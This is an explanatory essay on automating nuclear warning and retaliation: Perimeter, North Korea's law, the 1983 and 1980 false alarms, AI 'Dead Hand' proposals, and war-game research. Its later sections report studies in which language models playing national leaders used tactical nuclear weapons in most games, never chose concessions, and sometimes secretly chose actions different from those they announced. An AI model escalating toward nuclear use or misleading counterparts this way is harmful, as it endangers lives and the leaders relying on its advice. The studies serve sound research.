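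In *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, Galileo thinks that weapons of this kind narrow the margin for error, though they do not make war inevitable. The margin is thinnest in Korea. A 2022 North Korean law permits nuclear use if the government judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces is imminent, and orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. South Korea plans to hit North Korea's missiles if a launch looks imminent, and North Korea plans to launch them if that attack looks imminent, so if either side misjudges the other's intentions, it could set off both plans.

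## Should warning or retaliation be automated in case the command is destroyed?

North Korea's provision for an automatic strike responds to a fear that every nuclear-armed government has to some degree. A decapitation strike could kill the few people authorized to order retaliation, or cut their links to the forces, leaving surviving missiles without a launch order. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained many declassified American studies of this threat. According to Blair (2014), they all found that a small number of Soviet warheads could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders.

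Deep bunkers and airborne command posts help protect the command from attack. A government that doubts they would survive can also give officers launch authority in advance, launch on warning, or build a system that sends the order after the leaders are dead. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes American commanders as having authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Soviet leaders, who were used to strict control from the top, refused to delegate and automated part of the process.

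The Soviet solution is in one respect more cautious than launch on warning, though it sounds the most reckless of the three. A state that launches on warning acts on radar and satellite data that may be wrong, whereas the Soviet system waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so a faulty radar can't cause it to start a war.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet system is called Perimeter, or informally the Dead Hand. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, helped perfect it. In 1983 he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, testing whether a radio signal could get out through the mountain. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to a tribute to Yarynich by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012).

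Most accounts agree on the sequence:

1. The leadership switches the system on. In peacetime the Soviet launch network physically could not carry out a launch order. After a warning of attack, the top leaders would confer and could send the preliminary command that connected the network. According to Podvig, it also authorised at least one reserve command post to act alone if necessary.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. They measure ground tremors, radiation and air pressure, according to a magazine article quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).
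3. The system checks its links to the General Staff, the military high command in Moscow. If they work, somebody in charge may still be alive, and the system does nothing.
4. If the links are dead, the decision passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Command rockets take off and fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order. Surviving silo missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

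Accounts differ on when leaders would take the first step. Meduza (2025), summarising work by the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, describes leaders activating Perimeter before hostilities begin. Podvig thinks they would normally send the preliminary command only after detecting a missile attack, so the system would be live for perhaps half an hour. If they activated it before hostilities, it could be live through weeks of a crisis, with far more time for something to go wrong.

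On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence watched this rehearsal but did not at first understand it. By Blair's account, the first missile was a command rocket. A mock war room in Leningrad had sent part of the unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow, which passed the launch order to the rocket. From space, the rocket relayed the order to the second missile, in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

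### A machine or a crew?

Blair revealed the system in 1993 and said that it was almost entirely automatic but that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". The Roanoke Times (1993) reported that some American intelligence analysts thought at the time that such a system was unlikely but possible.

In Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted by Warrior Maven, the officers could choose whether to launch the rockets once the leaders had given permission, the ground had shaken and all communications had failed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) places three officers in the bunker, while Engadget's *Hitting the Books* describes a single low-ranking officer deciding whether it was doomsday.

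These accounts are less independent than they look, because much of the public's knowledge of Perimeter comes from one retired colonel, Yarynich. He gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, later talked to Hoffman, and in 2009 met Thompson and praised the system, as *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports. Blair also interviewed other people who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials corroborated parts of what they told him.

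The best document on whether Perimeter was fully automated is a 1985 Communist Party memo by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry. He complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis while notifying the adversary. Because he was still asking for such a system in the year Perimeter went on duty, Perimeter probably did not work that way.

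Podvig published the memo on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), and concluded that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) now writes that an automatic mode was possible in principle and that the capability existed in the 1980s, but the Soviet Union did not use it. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about what the equipment could do. There is no good evidence that anyone ever ran it without a crew, although a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war simply describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight.

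Podvig also doubts that the crew makes much difference. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, an electrical connection could do it just as well. This argument is persuasive for a massive attack, when all the signs agree, but less so for an unusual case. Podvig notes elsewhere that Soviet leaders might have left a single nuclear explosion unanswered, assuming it was an accident. An officer faced with one explosion and a dead communication line might reason the same way, but a circuit would not.

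### The mountain in the Urals

The question returned to the news in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) shows, from procurement records, a large expansion of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen mountain. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site, along with rock drills and mine ventilation. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* reports that a retired general, V.G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

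Podvig accepts the evidence of building work but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had ever switched the system off. A poster on the history of the unit that runs the bunker supports him. According to the translation on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the site relayed the order for a real test launch in February 2000, and the unit went on combat duty in 2017, though a Russian colonel gives 2023 for the facility itself. Podvig regards the bunker as one of many reserve command posts, and says that a command system that can survive an attack is a normal part of any nuclear force.

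A stronger bunker could reduce the need to launch on warning, as could interceptors around Washington. In 2020 President Putin said an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling nuclear forces was almost complete, according to LBC's *Russia plotting nuclear domesday bunker underneath remote mountain*.

### What removing the crew would add

The United States once had command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on missiles to broadcast launch orders if other links failed. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the hardware closely resembled what outsiders know of Perimeter, but a person had to decide to use it. E-6B aircraft now provide the backup link, which also requires a human decision.

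Ellsberg's formula shows what each arrangement adds to deterrence. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker would lose 60 if it struck first and met full retaliation, and 100 if the other side struck first. If the attacker can kill the leaders, retaliation is no longer certain, and the attacker's expected loss from striking first falls in proportion to the probability of retaliation.

| Arrangement | Chance that retaliation follows | Expected loss from striking first | Threshold for striking |
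|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 20% | 12 | 0.12 |
| Crew in a protected bunker | 80% | 48 | 0.48 |
| Fully automatic system | 98% | 59 | 0.59 |

The crewed bunker provides most of the benefit. Removing the crew raises the threshold a little further, or not at all if the attacker already expects the officers to obey.

Removing the crew also removes a check on false launch orders. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, and the link to headquarters has a one in 100 chance of failing. If the two were independent, the chance of both happening would be one in 100,000. But a heavy conventional attack on the capital could shake the sensors and cut the cables at the same time. If the link failed half the time when the sensors were wrong, the chance of both would be one in 2,000. A crew that refused nine false orders in ten would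 reduce the chance of a mistaken launch to one in 20,000.

The system does not deter an opponent who has never heard of it. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping the Dead Hand secret was "utter stupidity". Russian officials have since become more open about it, and in 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to it during a public quarrel with President Trump. Researchers have used war games to test whether opponents believe such threats.

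### North Korea's law

North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If the command system is in danger, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" could mean by machine or under a standing order that officers must follow without asking for approval. The law does not specify which, and there is no public evidence of an automatic launch system. In April 2024 state media reported that rocket units had practised the procedures for switching to a nuclear counterattack, which suggests that people still carry them out. If so, the law is a published form of conditional delegation.

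The North Korean law sets looser conditions than the Soviet Perimeter system, which required both nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact with Moscow. Under the law, a conventional attack that endangers the command system is enough to trigger retaliation. South Korea has long planned conventional strikes on the North's leadership in response to nuclear use, and a missile aimed at an ordinary headquarters could hit a cable or bunker that also serves the nuclear force. An officer who lost contact during such a war would have to guess whether the law now applied, and North Korea has no known missile-warning satellites that could help with that judgment.

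The law still makes sense for Pyongyang. When one man controls a small nuclear force, an enemy has a reason to try to kill him first, and a published promise of retaliation costs much less than a bunker like Russia's in the Urals. The promise deters by making a conventional war more dangerous for everyone, including Kim.

### The alarm of September 1983

Perimeter's last steps happen only after explosions, but the first step depends on a warning, and warnings have often been false. The best-known false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, at a command centre south of Moscow for Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the satellite images did not confirm a launch, and Petrov doubted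 that an American attack would begin with so few missiles, so he reported the alarm as false. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig disputes the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. He does not dispute Petrov's account or his courage. It took nerve to contradict the computers, because the satellites' designers took pride in having them assess the signals instead of people.

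The popular version depends on the Soviet Union being ready to launch on warning, but Blair and Podvig disagree about whether it was. Blair wrote that Moscow followed Washington in adopting that policy. Podvig argues that Moscow planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and that it had little choice because its radars were on Soviet territory and would have detected incoming missiles late. By one Soviet estimate, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would have survived, but those could still have destroyed 80 targets in the United States.

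Podvig considers the preliminary command the worst outcome that Petrov's alarm could have produced. That command still carried a risk, because it gave the reserve post authority to act alone. Two of Perimeter's safeguards would then have remained, the wait for explosions and the check for a working line. Neither was likely to fail in September 1983, when nobody was bombing Moscow, but both would be less reliable if Moscow were bombed in a conventional war.

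Russia's current doctrine allows for launch on warning. Podvig suspects that this statement is partly meant to make attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has changed little, but this is his inference from unchanged geography.

Other Soviet alarms came from people feeding the system false data. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran its computer in training mode without telling anyone. The simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

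### The alarms of June 1980

The American alarms of June 1980 lasted longer and involved more people. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023), Podvig reconstructed them from declassified documents.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The warning centre in Colorado, which received data from every sensor, reported that none of them had detected anything. False numbers kept appearing on screens, including 2,020 land-based missiles at one point and 220 that had supposedly already landed at another.

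By 2:49 everyone involved thought the data were wrong, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a conference of senior commanders, one level below the conference that brings in the president. That call set off other measures, including the takeoff of the Pacific commander's airborne command post. The alert ended after 33 minutes. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

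The cause was a 47-cent computer chip. The network constantly sent a message giving the number of incoming missiles, to show that its lines were working, and the chip put stray 2s into the message.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators could see direct data from satellites and some of the radars showing no attack, but they still gave weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them to. Podvig asks readers to imagine the same screen showing an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to the warning centre might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

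The episode is also an argument for more automation. The fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so a program that compared the screens with the raw satellite and radar data could have rejected the false attack in seconds. But a program that took its input from the faulty line and had authority to act on it would have received a report of 2,020 missiles with nothing to indicate that it was false.

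A machine making these assessments would also need a very low error rate. In 1979 and 1980, the first and lowest type of missile conference took place 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, almost always over something harmless. If software misread one in 10,000 of these events as an attack, it would raise a false alarm once every five to seven years on average.

### An American Dead Hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave less time between detection and impact. If detection, assessment and transmission of the order take eight minutes and the weapon arrives fifteen minutes after detection,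 the president has seven minutes to decide. If it arrives after eight minutes, the president has none, and an enemy might think that it could win by striking first. They therefore suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to "predetermined response decisions".

They repeated the call in 2024. Their case is stronger than comparisons with the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* suggest. A president woken at night with four minutes to choose from a list of strikes is not deliberating in any useful sense. A choice made beforehand, with advisers and more time, could be wiser. If operators still follow their checklists as mechanically as they did in 1980, the human part of the present system is already partly automatic.

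The Pentagon was not persuaded. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2019 that he supported military AI as strongly as anyone, except in nuclear command and control.

The biggest weakness in the proposal is the assumption that retaliation has to start before the enemy's weapons land. Missile submarines at sea would survive the attack and could fire hours or days later. The United States needs someone with authority to survive and be able to reach them, which calls for airborne command posts, clear rules of succession and, at some risk, delegation of launch authority. Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed response would also ease the time pressure, since a president who could choose to wait wouldn't need a machine to respond quickly. A predetermined response also can't take account of the circumstances, such as whether the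 attack was an accident or came from a third country.

The need for speed is a stronger argument for automating retaliation in states without submarines that can hide. But those states are also the least able to build reliable sensors, so the governments with the strongest motive to automate would probably build the least reliable systems.

### Detection, advice and launch

Stanford scholar Herbert Lin argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025 for weighing the costs and benefits of each use of AI in nuclear operations, which involve far more than the decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal combines three tasks whose costs and benefits look very different when weighed separately.

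| Task | What automation could add | What could go wrong | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Earlier and clearer warning | Unusual conditions or bad data produce a false attack | A second kind of sensor, and people who can see the raw data |
| Advising leaders | A quicker summary of the attack and the options | Leaders accept an assessment that nobody can explain | Time, and advisers who disagree |
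| Ordering retaliation | An order even if the leaders are dead | A mistaken strike that nobody can take back | Strict conditions, and a crew that can refuse |

Automation is easiest to justify for detection. Warning systems observe many launches a year, including missile tests and satellite launches, so software has plenty of real examples to learn from. If it identifies a launch two minutes sooner, the president may have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. It may also identify the cause of an odd signal, such as the sunlight that set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite warning system.

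Software for judging whether a set of launches is an attack has to learn from simulated attacks, as Horowitz noted, so it would learn its engineers' assumptions about how a war begins. Petrov relied on a similar assumption, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but it was his own and he could question it. The software's assumption would be harder to question, because a frightened person with a few minutes left would see it as a percentage on a screen.

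Podvig thinks critics worry about the wrong kind of automation. Machines already do much of the work of assessing warnings in both countries, and errors there can arm the rest of the system, while an automatic launch would happen only after several further conditions were met. He is probably right about where errors are most frequent, but an error in the launch step, though much rarer, would be much worse, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Warning errors call for better evidence and more time, while the launch step calls for a person with permission to refuse. Several governments have promised to keep a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have promised much less about warning and advice.

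### Poseidon

A state can also automate what happens after someone has given the order. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo about 20 metres long, meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. A person would decide to launch it, but it would then have to navigate, avoid obstacles and perhaps evade pursuers by itself.

Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018. In October 2025 he announced that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run, days after he announced a test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, interprets the Burevestnik announcement as a show for Washington because it followed Trump's cancellation of a planned summit in Budapest. Podvig noted that Putin spoke in November at an award ceremony for the designers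 of both weapons. Russia does not appear to have put Poseidon into regular service by 2026. The Insider's *Missing the mark*, written after the New START treaty expired that February, argues that Putin's new weapons only make Russia less secure.

Poseidon could help guarantee retaliation because no missile shield could stop it. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would need more than four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, so it is useless for a surprise attack on missiles or bombers. But Russia already has more warheads than any planned shield could intercept, so Poseidon adds little to its ability to retaliate.

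Leaders might also be unable to call the torpedo back during its four-day trip, because water blocks most radio signals. In that time a war can end, a government can fall, or the leaders can learn that they launched by mistake. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it lands within half an hour. The torpedo could break down on the way and leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed for another navy to find.

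North Korea says it has a smaller weapon of this type, the Haeil, and that one stayed underwater for more than 59 hours in a test in March 2023. Outsiders can't confirm the claim. If North Korean officers sent a Haeil towards a South Korean port under the automatic-strike law, then learned that Kim was alive and the line to his bunker had failed, they would probably have no way to stop it.

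## What do war games and experiments show about machines and escalation?

Researchers can't rerun a real crisis without the machines to see what difference they made, so they study invented ones. In a war game, players act as commanders or leaders and decide what to do in an invented conflict. In a survey experiment, people read slightly different versions of the same story, and researchers compare their answers. In some recent war games, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made the decisions instead of people.

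The clearest result is that people react much more strongly to a death than to the loss of a machine. The evidence that fast machines cause escalation comes from very few games, and the evidence on automated nuclear threats is mixed. None of these studies tested an automatic gun at a nuclear site.

### Machines on both sides

The best-known war game on machine speed is the one behind RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous systems and AI. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

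In this game, the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared. Instead the fighting spread until people died, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that".

The players had a mix of crewed and uncrewed forces, and the report suggests that crewed forces may deter better. One likely reason is that an attacker who kills a crew can expect a stronger response. However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve.

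Switching guns to automatic mode to look determined would work poorly as a signal around a nuclear site, where a rival cannot see a gun's settings. A government would have to announce the switch and hope the rival believed it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

RAND called the study exploratory, and it rests on a single game about conventional war. The weapons existed only in the game, so their behaviour reflected what people supposed such weapons would do. There was no matching game in which similar players had slower weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from speed. The game shows that people can lose control of fast machines in a plausible scenario, but not how often that would happen.

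Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later game with even more machines in the same waters, run in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution. In a South China Sea crisis set six years ahead, an American carrier group supported the Philippines, and both the United States and China deployed large fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The participating experts were testing proposed safety rules, so the game largely started from the premise that escalation was a danger. CNAS (2024) proposes such rules mainly to avoid incidents that might inflame tensions.

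### Losing a drone or losing a crew

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to advise an American commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The seven games differed only in what the teams read about the aircraft. Four teams read that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

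All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is one in 35. The sample is small, but the split is unlikely to be luck.

The teams' discussions help explain the result. One officer whose team had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond, because they feared that inaction would invite more attacks, but they chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

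Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses that ranged from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. Real events fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down an American naval drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

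This suggests that if a gun defending a missile field shot down an unarmed foreign drone, that alone would probably not provoke an armed response. Mistaking a crewed foreign aircraft for a drone would be more dangerous, much as Patriot batteries mistook friendly jets for missiles in 2003. The gun should therefore lean towards holding fire when a target might be carrying people.

The games differ from a nuclear crisis in several ways. The players were Americans, no opposing team reacted to their decisions, and the drones were remotely piloted. One participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", but a drone watching an opponent's missile launchers is worth much more to its owner. A government that lost several such drones in an hour might conclude that its opponent was blinding it before an attack. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could lead to stronger responses, particularly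 from a state with few drones.

Rivals could also provoke each other more when only machines are at risk. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of his talk, describes this as a moral hazard that makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

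Whether drones make a crisis safer overall depends on how many more incidents they cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 20 per cent chance of leading to military strikes, and shooting down a drone a 3 per cent chance. If using drones means five shootdowns instead of one, the chance that at least one leads to strikes is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 per cent, so the crisis is safer. With ten shootdowns the chance is about 26 per cent, so it is more dangerous. The break-even point is about seven shootdowns. Lin-Greenberg's experiments measure how people respond to one loss but do not estimate how many extra losses drones would cause, so on their own they cannot show whether drones make a crisis safer overall.

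### Would anyone believe an automated threat?

A government may want its opponent to know that a machine will respond. The opponent knows that a leader who threatens nuclear war can always decide not to carry out the threat, and a machine that launches automatically would remove much of that choice. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

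Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automating nuclear launch makes a threat more believable. Their story is set in 2030, when Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, President Putin only warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In the second, he threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so, but keeps the final decision. In the third, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically when it detects a NATO attack. The researchers gave the story to two groups of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament.

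| Group | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Willingness to attack anyway | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower with automation | No clear difference |

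The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat that Putin would carry out himself. The first survey said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later surveys to make the test harder.

The public found the automated threat more believable, but in the second survey they were not clearly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were more willing to give in, but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The 9-point difference among MPs amounts to about ten people, so another sample could easily show a smaller or larger one.

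Openly threatening nuclear use had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also worked against the side making them, by increasing public support for higher defence spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament.

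The machine in this story would respond to a conventional attack, so it is closer to North Korea's law on automatic retaliation than to Russia's Perimeter. In the story, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was on. Real governments would seldom be that certain, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect doubt to weaken such a threat.

An automatic gun at a base deters by making an attack look futile, so it does not depend on this kind of belief. Announcing that the gun fires without approval would add little deterrence, unless opponents expected human operators to hesitate.

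Machines also give an opponent something to hack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published in 2023, played by military officers, officials and academics. In a tense crisis, many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. The games concerned the command system itself, but a base that connected its guns to the same network could give an intruder another way in.

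### Language models in command

Early studies of language models in military crises found them aggressive and erratic. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported on simulated conflicts between invented countries in which most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Companies have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, which were no more cautious in the next study.

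In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

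Each model led a side 14 times. The table shows how often it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice, by accident) |

Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, and strategic ones can destroy cities or missile fields in the opponent's homeland. In about 650 choices, no model picked one of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from minor concessions to surrender. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

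The accidents in the last column were built into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only that model was told it was an accident. Two games ended in all-out war because of these accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

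GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A deadline in the game also differs from a short warning time. It set the turn on which the model would lose, but did not require the model to respond faster.

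Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubt that the models themselves cause escalation. Their 2026 paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes three tests in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

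League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. They also let their players describe any move they liked, while Payne's models chose from a list. They do not know which difference mattered. Other analysts blame the models' training data, which contains more writing on threats and nuclear strategy than on how to calm a crisis. Running the same model thousands of times would not settle this, since it would repeat the same bias each time. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the aims and the list of moves separately.

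A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed which country had the leading role and added some sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

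In the escalation scenarios, Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

Some of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from how each study counts. Payne counts whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and the games averaged about 16 turns. A model that used them on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. But Payne's models did so in 32 of the 42 times they played a leader, or 76 per cent. (League and Dawson cite 95 per cent, which counts games instead of players.) The remaining gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which an opponent strikes back, losses build up and one side has to lose.

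### Advice to leaders

These results have little bearing on the guns at a nuclear site. The software in such a gun sorts radar and camera contacts to identify targets. It may fire at the wrong aircraft, but it doesn't weigh threats or guess what a foreign leader intends, and it can't recommend a nuclear strike. It also has no time to write an analysis when a drone is a few seconds away.

Language models are more likely to affect a crisis by advising people than by controlling weapons directly. Jensen and colleagues count seven states that have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but these promises do not stop an officer from asking a model to summarise the night's reports or suggest responses. Someone could also ask a model whether to switch a base's guns to automatic mode, and its advice would then indirectly affect the base's defences.

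A model's advice may depend on chance. In the benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get opposite recommendations. A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

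On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies. For example, some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by up to 8 percentage points for some models and had no clear effect on others. Another study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

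The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question is a narrow test. A real adviser could ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the other side. It is also unclear whether leaders would follow a machine's advice. The automation-bias experiments suggest that some would accept it too readily, but those experiments involved simpler tasks, such as identifying aircraft.

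### The missing experiment

Each of these studies gave machines a different role, which makes their results hard to combine.

| Study | What the machine did | Who made the decisions | Did an opponent react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Fought as an autonomous weapon | People | Yes |
| Lin-Greenberg | Flew as a remotely piloted drone | Military teams | No |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Controlled a nuclear launch | Citizens and MPs | No |
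| Payne | Led a country | Language models | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised a country | Language models | No |

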